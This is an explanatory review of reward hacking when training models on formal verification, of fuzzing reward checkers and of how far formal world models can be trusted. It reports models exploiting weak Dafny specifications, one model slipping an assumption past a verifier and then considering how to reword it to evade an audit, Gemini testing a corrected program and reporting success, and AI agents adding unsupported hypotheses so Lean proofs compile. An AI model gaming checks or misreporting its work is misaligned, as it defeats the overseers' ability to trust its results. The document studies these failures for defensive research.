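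### A reward that rose from 2.2% to 58.1%

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on programming problems translated into Dafny, using 618 for training and 265 for validation. Each problem had a description in English, a specification, and a method with an empty body. The model wrote eight programs per problem, and the training algorithm made the better-scoring ones more likely. A program earned 1 if Dafny verified it, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. A program that changed a precondition or postcondition, or used a known trick for bypassing the proof, such as `assume false`, earned 0 even if Dafny verified it.

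The average reward on the validation problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581, out of a maximum of 1. Programs that compiled but failed verification earned 0.1, so Dafny verified between 53% and 58% of the programs by the end. The upper figure assumes that none of the unverified programs compiled. The lower one assumes that all of them did, in which case the verified share p satisfies p + 0.1 × (1 − p) = 0.581.

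Tan then examined the model's programs for five of the validation problems. They were often very short and changed less and less as training went on. Two kinds of specification let the model earn the full reward without solving the problem.

In a problem called Cowbell Packing, the only postcondition was that the result must not be negative. The model submitted the single line `result := 0;`, which Dafny correctly accepted because zero is not negative.

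In Farm-area, the specification defined a function `RemainingFarmArea`, which computes a × b − a − b + 1 from the farm's dimensions, and a postcondition required the program's result to equal the function's value. The model submitted a program that called the function and returned its value. Dafny again correctly verified the program, because it satisfied the postcondition.

The first program gives wrong answers to the problem as stated in English. The second gives the right answer for every farm if the formula is right, so someone who only wanted a working program could use it. It is still a poor training example, because the model earned full reward for copying a name out of the specification. Marking the function as `ghost`, which in Dafny restricts it to specifications and proofs, would have blocked the call, although the model could still have copied the formula.

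Tan's check for changed specifications missed both programs because the model hadn't changed the specifications. The specification was a proxy reward, in the sense of the hackability theorems, and the software that computed this reward worked as designed.

Tan concludes that the rise to 58.1% overstates the model's progress, but five problems are too few to show by how much.

### Training on better specifications

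To remove such problems, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 score each problem from 0 to 3 on three points: how well the specification matched the English description, how much of the solution it gave away, and how hard the problem was. The filter kept problems that scored at least 2 for match and at least 1 for difficulty, even if the specification gave away a little of the solution. Only 196 of the 677 problems from the original source passed. Across all eight sources, 1,149 of 2,334 passed.

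| Problems | Model size | Attempts | Before training | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 7 billion | 1 | 2.2% | 58.1% | 53.9% |
| Filtered | 7 billion | 1 | 0.3% | 24.7% | 9.7% |
| Filtered | 30 billion | up to 4 | 5.4% | 32.5% | 31.1% |

The first two rows give the average reward, including partial credit. The third gives the share of problems the model solved within four attempts.

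Tan's summary reports that the pass rate on the filtered problems improved from 9.7% to 31.1%, but these are the final results of two different systems. The later system used a larger model and showed it Dafny's error messages after each failed attempt, and Tan acknowledges that the comparison can't isolate the effect of this feedback. The larger model's own rise, from 5.4% to 31.1%, is better evidence that training on filtered problems works.

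The error messages seem to have helped little. In the validation episodes Tan logged, the model solved 87 problems on the first attempt. When the first attempt failed, it recovered in only 3 of 233 cases. During training, it often responded to an error by submitting an empty or nearly empty program.

Filtering also made learning harder. The training algorithm compares several programs for the same problem, so there is no training signal when they all get the same score. If each of eight programs succeeds with probability p, the chance that some succeed and some fail is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. This is 99% for p = 0.5 but 8% for p = 0.01. An unskilled model can sometimes satisfy a weak specification early in training, and the algorithm then reinforces whatever produced those successes.

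### Scoring a specification by what it rules out

Tan's filter uses a language model to judge each specification. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how weak a specification is by running tests. In its task, the model receives a finished Dafny program and writes the specification. People are slow at this work. *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that two computer scientists needed about 220 hours to write specifications for 50 simple programs.

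If the reward depended only on verification, the model could earn it by writing `ensures true`, which every program satisfies. Huang and colleagues therefore distinguish soundness, which means the specification allows everything the program does, from completeness, which means it allows nothing else. Dafny's verifier checks only soundness.

To estimate completeness, they ran each program on inputs suggested by a language model, then had the model propose wrong outputs for the same inputs. A good specification should reject these outputs. Their example is a method that returns the largest element of a list, or −1 if the list is empty. The table shows which wrong outputs three possible specifications reject.

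| Input | Wrong output | Non-empty list; result at least as large as every element | Same, but result must be in the list | Same, and −1 for an empty list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 14 | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 100 | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 3 | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| empty | 99 | accepts | accepts | rejects |

The first specification accepts 99 for the empty list because its precondition excludes that case, so it places no condition on the output.

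A specification earns 0.05 if the program can extract it from the model's reply, 0.15 more if it compiles, 0.30 more if Dafny verifies it, and up to 0.50 more depending on the share of wrong outputs it rejects. The three specifications in the table would earn 0.625, 0.875 and 1. `ensures true` would otherwise earn 0.50, while a serious attempt that compiled but failed to verify would earn only 0.20. Huang and colleagues therefore give trivial specifications a reward of zero, so that the model doesn't learn to produce them.

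A 7-billion-parameter model had eight attempts at writing a specification for each of 232 long programs that were not in its training data. After reinforcement learning, the share of programs with a verified specification rose from 11.21% to 16.81%, and the share of wrong outputs that the specifications rejected rose from 21.35% to 27.00%. The trained model's specifications still accepted most of the wrong outputs.

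Stronger specifications also help with verification, because when one method calls another, Dafny verifies the caller using the called method's specification and ignores its code. If the specification of a maximum method doesn't require the result to be in the list, Dafny can't use that fact to verify the caller, even though it is true.

Both parts of the reward, the tests and verification, were necessary. When a smaller model was trained without the tests, its specifications rejected fewer wrong outputs. Rewarding only the tests made its specifications reject far more wrong outputs, but fewer of the specifications verified than before training. The extreme case is `ensures false`, which rejects every output, including correct ones.

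Huang and colleagues also compared SpecRL with a method based on Yan and colleagues' reward, which gives full credit to a specification if Dafny can prove that it implies a reference specification. This reward works badly when the reference is weak. For a method that searches a list for a name, the reference required only that the name be in the list if the method returns true. A program that always returns false satisfies this, and the reference rejected only two of eight wrong outputs. The method based on Yan and colleagues' reward produced a slightly stronger specification that rejected five. Because that specification already earned full credit, the reward gave no incentive to strengthen it. SpecRL's specification required the method to return true exactly when the name is in the list, and it rejected all eight.

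Such tests could also screen specifications before a model trains on them, if the author has a correct solution to each problem. The Cowbell Packing specification would score badly because it accepts 0, 6 and 8 when the right answer is 7. The Farm-area specification would get a perfect score because it contains the formula and so rejects every wrong answer, but containing the formula also makes Farm-area a poor exercise.

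A finite set of tests can also miss weaknesses in a specification. The specification here is judged against the program, so if the program has a bug, a complete specification describes the buggy behavior.

### Keeping the specification fixed

A model that writes code for a given specification can take a different shortcut by changing the specification. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, freeze the specification before training and run two checks on every submission. One compares the submitted specification with the original, clause by clause. The other looks for commands that make the verifier accept something without proof. A submission that fails either check counts as a failure even if the verifier accepts it.

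| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Verified, with the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Unfinished proof, with the original specification | 0 to 1 |
| Changed specification | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| Assumes something it should prove | −2 or less |

The score for an unfinished proof depends on how many of the required facts Dafny can prove. Suppose a problem has two postconditions and one array access that must stay within bounds. Postconditions have a weight of 1 and array accesses a weight of 0.5. If Dafny can prove everything except one postcondition, the score is (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1)/1.5 = 0.67. If the model deletes the unproved postcondition, the verifier accepts the program, but the score falls to 0 or below.

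Ma and colleagues fix the list of required facts before the episode starts, so a model can't raise its score by adding and proving trivial invariants.

Ma and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model to write both the code and the proof on DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs. The share of unseen problems it solved rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. It reached 71.0% when rewarded only for complete success. When every attempt in a group fails, they all score zero under that reward, so the algorithm can't learn from them, as in Tan's experiment. These results are slightly optimistic because Ma and colleagues chose the best checkpoint using the same 124 problems on which they report results.

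The audit was needed in practice for one problem whose specification no program could satisfy. The model recognized this and inserted an assumption, and the verifier then reported that it had proved everything. The audit rejected the program. In its next turn, the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would pass the audit.

Ma and colleagues point out that the two checks aren't equally reliable. The comparison has a known correct answer, since the specification either matches or doesn't. The search for forbidden commands can miss any that aren't on its list. By the end of training, the audit rejected almost no submissions on DafnyBench, which shows that the model had almost stopped using the listed tricks, but the count wouldn't include tricks missing from the list.

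Freezing a specification doesn't correct its flaws, however. In Cowbell Packing, `result := 0;` leaves the specification intact and contains no assumptions, so it would get the top score here too.

Ma and colleagues also tested how well verification matches practical usefulness. For each bug report from a Python project, the model had to write both a patch for the project and a verified program that captured the required behavior. After training, up to 89.9% of the programs passed verification, but at most 72.5% of the patches passed the project's hidden tests. The gap is partly in implementation, because the verifier never checks the patch and a model can prove the right behavior in one program but fail to produce it in another.

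These safeguards work only if the model being trained cannot tamper with any part of the checking pipeline.

### Fuzzing reward checkers before training

The software that turns a model's answer into a reward can have bugs. One way to find them is fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs, often deliberately awkward ones, and looking for any it handles wrongly. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, fuzzed three kinds of reward checker: those for final answers to math problems, commands in JSON format, and short Python programs.

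Ray wrote a faulty and a strict version of each checker. The faulty math checker accepted an answer if the first number in it was right. If the right answer is 12, it would accept "12 looks tempting, but the final answer is 15". The faulty Python checker accepted programs that merely printed the expected text. The faulty checkers accepted 83% of the generated wrong answers for math, 87% for JSON and 56% for Python, and the strict ones accepted none.

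When checks were added one at a time, requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced the number of wrong math answers accepted from 100 to 28 out of 120, and comparing numbers more strictly removed the rest. For Python, ignoring printed text reduced the number of wrong answers accepted from 55 to 26 out of 100, and hidden tests removed the rest.

Faults like these are easy to find by trial and error. In 94 of 100 trials, a random search through prepared answers took at most two attempts to find a wrong math answer that earned reward. A simple learning algorithm trained on the faulty math checker reached an average reward of 0.97, but only about 17% of its answers were correct.

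Ray planted the faults and designed the test cases to trigger them, so the percentages don't show how common such bugs are in practice. The training experiments didn't use a language model. The strict checkers' results of zero apply only to the generated cases.

Tests of existing software gave more ambiguous results. The library math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. Those 10 mentioned the right number in a sentence but didn't mark it as the final answer, so whether accepting them is a bug depends on the rules of the task. The library jsonschema accepted none of 80 faulty commands, but it couldn't read any of them, so the result is vacuous and doesn't show how the library treats input it can read.

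### What proof and fuzzing each find

Ray didn't test a Dafny checker, but the same method would work on one. The table shows what a Dafny proof and a fuzzer could be expected to find.

| Fault | Dafny proof | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| The program is wrong for one input in four billion | Finds it, if the specification covers that case | Almost certainly misses it |
| The specification requires only a non-negative result | Misses it | Finds it by submitting a program that returns 0 |
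| The specification contains a function that computes the answer | Misses it | Finds it by submitting a program that calls the function |
| The checker allows a command that skips the proof | Misses it | Finds it if the fuzzer tries that command |
| The checker looks for the original postcondition but also accepts it inside a comment | Misses it | Finds it if the fuzzer moves the postcondition there |

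In the first row, a million random inputs would have about a 1 in 4,000 chance of finding the error, while a proof covers all four billion inputs. In the other rows, either the program meets the specification given to the verifier, or the verifier is prevented from checking it properly. A fuzzer can find these faults because its author decides independently which submissions should fail.

For Tan's problems, this could have taken little compute. Before training, someone could have submitted ten lazy programs to each of the 618 training problems, such as one that returns 0, one that returns the first input, and one that calls a function from the specification. That would have taken 6,180 runs of the verifier, about 3% of the roughly 200,000 that Tan estimates for the first training run. It would have exposed both patterns that Tan later found by hand. A person would still have to look at each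 problem that a lazy program solved, since a few problems may really be that easy.

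## How far a hand-written formal model can be trusted

Training favored programs that exploited weak Dafny specifications, and an agent that learns or plans in a formal model can exploit the model's errors in much the same way. If an error makes a bad policy look better than a good one, the agent chooses the bad policy, even though every theorem about the model is still true.

### Models that rank policies differently

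*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* makes this precise. Take two transition functions, T for the real environment and T′ for a model of it, with the same states, actions, rewards, starting states and discount factor. Let J_T(π) be the expected return of policy π under T. T and T′ are exploitable, for a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π) < J_T′(π′)

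Skalse and colleagues' definition of "hackable" can be applied to transition functions instead of reward functions. A formal model is then hackable if some policy π′ scores higher than another policy π under the model's transitions but lower under the real ones. An agent that trusts the model prefers π′ to π and does worse in reality.

The main theorem has the same form as Skalse and colleagues' Theorem 1: any two transition functions are exploitable unless they rank all policies in the set identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. It assumes finitely many states, all reachable, and at least two actions. It also assumes that the set contains at least one policy whose action probabilities we can change slightly in any direction without leaving the set. This holds for the sets of all policies, of nearly optimal policies and of almost deterministic policies.

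Skalse and colleagues' proof doesn't apply here, because it relies on visit counts that stay the same when the reward changes, and changing the transition function changes them. The new proof is based on how the return depends on the policy. A policy's values solve a system of linear equations, as they did for the repairable machine, so the return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities. If the return's direction of steepest increase differs between T and T′ at some policy, a small change to that policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other, which gives the pair π, π′. If the directions agree throughout a small region, they agree everywhere, because an equation between ratios of polynomials that holds throughout a small region holds everywhere they are defined. T and T′ then rank all policies identically.

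The theorem doesn't measure how much damage a model's errors can do. A model will usually be exploitable whether a single probability is off by 0.001 or the model is wrong everywhere.

It also doesn't cover finite sets of policies. Skalse and colleagues' corrected second theorem guarantees a useful partner for reward functions on finite sets, but transition functions have no such guarantee. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* misleadingly describes this as exploitation persisting in finite sets. The counterexample has three policies: one earns 1 at every step, one earns 0 at every step, and the third always earns something in between. Their order is the same under every transition function, so no two transition functions are exploitable and a wrong model would do no harm.

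### One wrong entry in a hundred

Suppose an environment has 50 states with two actions each, and its formal model is right for 99 of the 100 state-action pairs. In the remaining pair, the action is pulling a lever, which earns 10 in the model but 0 in the environment. Pressing a button in another state earns 5 in both. Both actions end the episode and are equally far from the start, and nothing else earns a reward. The policy that is optimal in the model therefore pulls the lever and earns 0 instead of 5.

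This error is in the reward function, so it counts as reward hacking, which the same theorem covers. A wrong transition can do the same harm. Suppose the lever opens a door that leads to a full vault worth 10 in the model but to an empty vault in the real environment. The model's reward for each vault is correct, and only one transition is wrong.

The 99% figure weights every pair equally, but an optimizing agent seeks out the pairs to which the model assigns the most reward. The error would be harmless if the model gave the lever any reward below 5, because the best policy would still press the button. The opposite error, where the model underestimates the best action, is harder to notice. If the lever really earned 10 and the model gave it 0, the agent would press the button, receive 5 as predicted, and never discover the lever's higher reward.

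### How much error a planner can tolerate

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also gives a result that takes the size of the error into account. Two transition functions are ε-exploitable if some pair of policies satisfies both inequalities in the definition by more than ε. Let the rewards lie between 0 and 1. For each state and action, take the largest difference between the probabilities that T and T′ give to any set of next states, and let δ be the maximum of these differences. Then T and T′ are not ε-exploitable as long as 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps that matter to the agent, is at most

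H(ε, δ) = [ 1 + ε + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2

For δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, H is 11, which allows a discount factor of up to about 0.909. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the same ε, δ would have to be about 0.0001. A horizon nine times as long therefore requires a model roughly a hundred times as accurate. The bound can't be improved in general, because a two-state example attains it.

The repairable machine shows that a large error can do little harm. The faulty Python version breaks with probability 0.6 instead of 0.4, so δ is 0.2. The discount factor is 0.5 and the rewards span 15 units, from −5 to 10. The theorem guarantees that no two policies swap order with a gap of more than 5 in both versions. The best policy doesn't change, since repairing still beats never repairing, by 13.1 to 12.5.

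For the lever with the wrong vault, δ is 1, because the model is completely wrong about where the door leads. H is then only 1 + ε. If we tolerate reversals of up to half the largest reward, the guarantee covers discount factors up to 1/3, which is too low for most tasks. The 99 correct pairs don't improve this, because δ depends only on the worst pair.

### Comparing the model with something else

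Applying the theorem requires a value for δ, which nobody knows for a hand-written model of a real system, so the model's author has to look for errors in other ways. The table lists five methods and shows how each would apply to the lever.

| Method | Gap it narrows | The false reward of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying recorded transitions | Implementation or modelling, depending on the source of the record | Found if the record includes the lever |
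| Generating the running code from the definition | Implementation | Copied into the code |
| Proving two independent definitions equivalent | Mainly specification | Found unless both contain the same mistake |
| Proving that expected behavior is possible | Specification | Missed |
| Human review of statements | Specification, and modelling if the reviewer knows the real system | Found if the reviewer knows the right value |

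Replay has a good record in software verification. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, a LessWrong post by researchers in formal verification, describes how one of them and several colleagues compared the Go code of GossipSub, a protocol for passing messages between computers, with a model in the proof assistant ACL2s. They used unit tests and property-based tests, which check a stated property on many generated inputs. Such tests have to run the original code. The post also reports that an early version of Google's Gemini, when asked to test a deliberately faulty sorting program, corrected the program, tested the corrected version and reported success.

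Like the piece-counting rule in the chess-like game, the lever may never come up in random play. Suppose reaching it takes ten correct choices in a row between two options. A random player then gets there in only one episode out of 1,024 on average. The model's own best policy goes straight to the lever, so running that policy in the real environment for one episode is enough to test it. This check finds rewards that the model overestimates, but it won't find a reward that the model underestimates, because nothing in the model leads the policy there.

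Generating the running code from the definition would have prevented the mismatch between TorchLean's two gridworlds. A commenter on the LessWrong post suggests writing software in Lean from the start, so that only the compiler can introduce a difference. One of the authors replied that most programmers will stay with Python and TypeScript for the foreseeable future. This seems right for reinforcement learning too, because so many simulators already exist.

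A compiler can also be verified. CompCert, a C compiler, has a machine-checked proof that the compiled program is equivalent to the source. According to lecture slides by Sergey, this took 146,000 lines of specifications and proofs, and it still assumes that the parser and the description of the hardware are correct. A verified compiler would not correct the lever's false reward of 10, because the generated environment would still give that reward during training.

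### Two definitions of one environment

If two people define the same deterministic environment separately, they can compare the results by proof. They need a function f that translates each state of the first definition into a state of the second, and three facts:

- f sends the first starting state to the second.
- In s and f(s), every action earns the same reward, and either both episodes end or neither does.
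- Stepping and then translating gives the same state as translating and then stepping: f(next₁(s, a)) = next₂(f(s), a).

By induction, any list of actions produces the same rewards under both definitions. If the second definition gave the lever a reward of 0, the proof would fail at that pair because it would require showing that 10 = 0.

Suppose each author gets a particular rule wrong one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both get it wrong one time in a hundred, and even then the proof that their definitions match fails unless they made the same mistake. But if both worked from a manual that wrongly gives the lever a reward of 10, both definitions will use 10 and the proof won't catch the error. Two definitions written by the same language model could share mistakes for similar reasons.

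There is little evidence for this method. TorchLean's theorems about the two forms of its gridworld are proofs of this type, but one form was derived from the other, so the theorems don't show how often independent authors disagree.

### Checking what a statement allows

An author can also prove that expected behavior is possible, such as reaching the goal in the gridworld with the dangerous bottom row. In the lever example, however, she could prove that the agent can earn 5 without finding the error. She would find it by trying to prove that the agent can't earn more than 5, so it is worth also proving that unintended behavior is impossible.

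Coretto (2026), in *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics*, gives an example of a formal statement that was too weak. One of the five results he formalized in Lean requires an unfavorable event to be unlikely. An early version bounded the event's probability by c/p for some constant c, where p is the number of variables. The file compiled, and Lean flagged only the missing proof. But for any fixed p, choosing c = p makes the bound 1, which every probability satisfies. Anyone looking for a case that the statement rules out would have found none and noticed the error. Coretto also cites a project on statistical learning theory in which three wrongly formalized statements passed repeated checks by AI agents before a person constructed counterexamples.

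### Reading the statements

Human review is the most direct check on the specification gap. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) tries to make this review manageable for research papers in economics and computation. Language models wrote 986,391 lines of Lean, including full formalizations of 20 papers. For each paper, people read only a short file with the definitions and theorem statements, and a language model acts as a second reviewer. Garg reports that mistakes are most common in the translation from paper to Lean, a step the compiler can't check.

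Reviewers can safely skip the lemmas behind a theorem, because the kernel checks those. Definitions are riskier, because an error in a shared library definition changes the meaning of any statement in the short file that uses it. Garg acknowledges that people have not validated much of the library. Another project with the same name, by Bei and colleagues, has Lean experts write the main definitions and leaves only the proofs to language models. This is slower but suits environments better, because an environment's transition and reward functions are themselves definitions, and someone has to read all of them.

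One commenter on the LessWrong post writes the main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible, so that any mistakes are his own and, he hopes, random. This makes sense when an AI system is rewarded for accepted proofs, since a subtly weaker statement could make the reward easier to earn.

### What a successful build certifies

According to Coretto, the kernel certifies that the conclusion holds if the hypotheses do. It doesn't check whether the hypotheses are reasonable, whether the statement expresses the intended claim, or whether the claim was worth proving. Even this guarantee depends on several things that someone has to trust or check separately.

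| Part | What can go wrong | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | A bug lets it accept a false statement | Checking the proof with a second, separately written kernel |
| Added axioms | An assumption is false | The command `#print axioms`, which lists them |
| Placeholders | `sorry` stands in for a missing proof | Lean's warning, and `sorryAx` in the same list |
| Compiler | The program behaves differently from the definition | Tests, or a verified compiler |

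The risk from the kernel also applies to proof assistants other than Lean. According to *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, the developers of Agda, another proof assistant, had 9 open and 74 closed reports of proofs of false statements. A commenter on the post knew of no holes in Lean's kernel, but that was before the soundness bugs of 2026.

Added axioms are easier to abuse than kernel bugs. Suppose someone working on the repairable machine assumes that repairs are free:

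```lean
axiom repair_is_free : ∀ s : State, reward s .repair = 0

theorem anything (P : Prop) : P :=
  absurd (repair_is_free .broken) (by decide)

#print axioms anything
```

The definition gives a reward of −5 for repairing a broken machine, so the axiom contradicts it and any statement P can be proved. Lean accepts the file without a warning, and only the last line shows that the theorem depends on `repair_is_free`. An axiom can also be a legitimate placeholder for a later proof. Coretto mentions a statistics library, StatLean, with 44 axioms, most of which are standard results that the library doesn't yet prove.

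If the author had made the same assumption a hypothesis of the theorem, `#print axioms` wouldn't list it. The theorem would be vacuous, and nothing in Lean's output would show this. Coretto reports a similar case in a project on asymptotic statistics. AI agents struggling with a proof added four hypotheses that the textbook didn't support, and the file compiled with no placeholders and only the standard axioms. The team removed the four hypotheses after comparing each one with the book.

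Much more prominent results have had the same problem. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal system had proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can become infinite in finite time under a smooth external force. It also released a Lean proof. Coretto notes that critics soon argued that the Lean theorem establishes less than the accompanying paper claims, so the dispute was about what the theorem states.

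### World models as a basis for guarantees

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes formal models as a foundation for the safety of AI systems in general. In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier supplies evidence, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

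Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that anyone can write such a world model. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and even if they did, it would be very hard to measure the initial conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that researchers don't yet know what much of the RNA in the human body does, so they can hardly predict formally what a new molecule would do there.

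Dickson also says the advocates promise failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe replied that this misrepresents the proposal, because a safety specification can set a limit on the probability of harm. That answers the charge of perfectionism, but the probability will still be miscalculated if the model is wrong.

A better answer to Dickson is to make the model an over-approximation, which allows everything the real system might do and possibly more. The exploitability theorem is less of a problem for such models, because it compares two transition functions, while a guarantee that covers a range of possibilities holds for the real system if its behavior is in that range. Suppose the model specifies only that the lever earns between 0 and 10. A cautious agent compares the lever's guaranteed 0 with the button's guaranteed 5 and presses the button.

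The range also has to be narrow enough to prove something. A car model that allows for the brakes not working at all is broad enough, but it can guarantee safety only if the car stays parked. In a comment under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of the framework's co-authors, a critic calls it "risible" to claim that useful over-approximations are feasible. The critic adds that a real guarantee would make it pointless to monitor a system while it runs. The second objection is weak, because every such guarantee assumes that the model is right, and a monitor tests that assumption, as in the work on cars.

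The first objection is much harder to answer for people than for cars. The reply's author thinks the approach is useful for AI systems that could become unsafe to talk to because they might exploit human psychology. A commenter under the reply asks how anyone would write a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or even specify that an AI must not exploit it. The models in the cases described so far cover only games, simple machines, vehicles and programs.

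The two sides are closer on software. One commenter who considers most of the plan unrealistic still thinks AI could help secure software with formal methods. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software written by AI but doesn't regard it as a substitute for other safety work. Even for software, whoever writes a proof has to decide how much of the underlying system to model. A proof about a program usually assumes that memory keeps what the program stores there. The LessWrong post gives the example of RowHammer, an attack that breaks this assumption by repeatedly accessing memory cells to change the data in neighboring ones.

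The post's main warning is that AI systems trained to produce proofs will learn to cheat. A commenter replied that proof assistants are still closer than other systems to being safe against such cheating, and that Lean's weaknesses come from a lack of effort rather than a fundamental obstacle. The authors agreed and are working on better specifications and hardened proof checkers.

### Models that change with the environment

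A fixed model can also become wrong when the world changes. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, proposes agents that keep revising their world model and verify it again after each revision. The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments.

The running example is a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse without hitting anyone. It has mostly driven along the main corridor, and its learned model wrongly shows a rarely used shortcut as free of forklifts. The verifier should therefore mark the shortcut as uncertified until the robot has enough data about it. More generally, the agent would keep estimating how much its model differs from the real environment, and plan fewer steps ahead where the error may be large. This fits the safe-horizon theorem, which requires a shorter horizon for a less accurate model.

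Delgrange wants to build on safe policy improvement, in which the agent keeps every model that is consistent with its data and changes its policy only if the new policy is better in all of them. Suppose the agent earns 5 by pressing the button and has never pulled the lever. Models in which the lever earns 10 and models in which it earns 0 both fit the data, so the agent stays with the button. If the lever earns 10, the agent misses out on 5 per episode until it tries the lever. According to Delgrange, existing methods of this kind need a lot of data and don't scale to general environments.

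When something unexpected happens, such as a blocked corridor, a language model would revise the specification and write a new world model as a program. A model checker would then verify the program, and the agent would collect new data and repeat the process. Delgrange acknowledges that the generated programs may be inconsistent, that verification may be too slow, and that errors may build up as the model and the specification drift.

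Letting the language model revise the specification seems the riskiest part. When a corridor is blocked, the world model should change, but the rule against hitting people should not. If the language model can edit both, it can make a failed verification succeed by weakening the rule, which is why Ma and colleagues froze their specifications before training. Delgrange also suggests using successful verification as a reward for training the language model. Even with a fixed rule, the language model could then earn reward by describing a warehouse with no forklifts, unless the reward also depended on how well the description matched the robot's observations.
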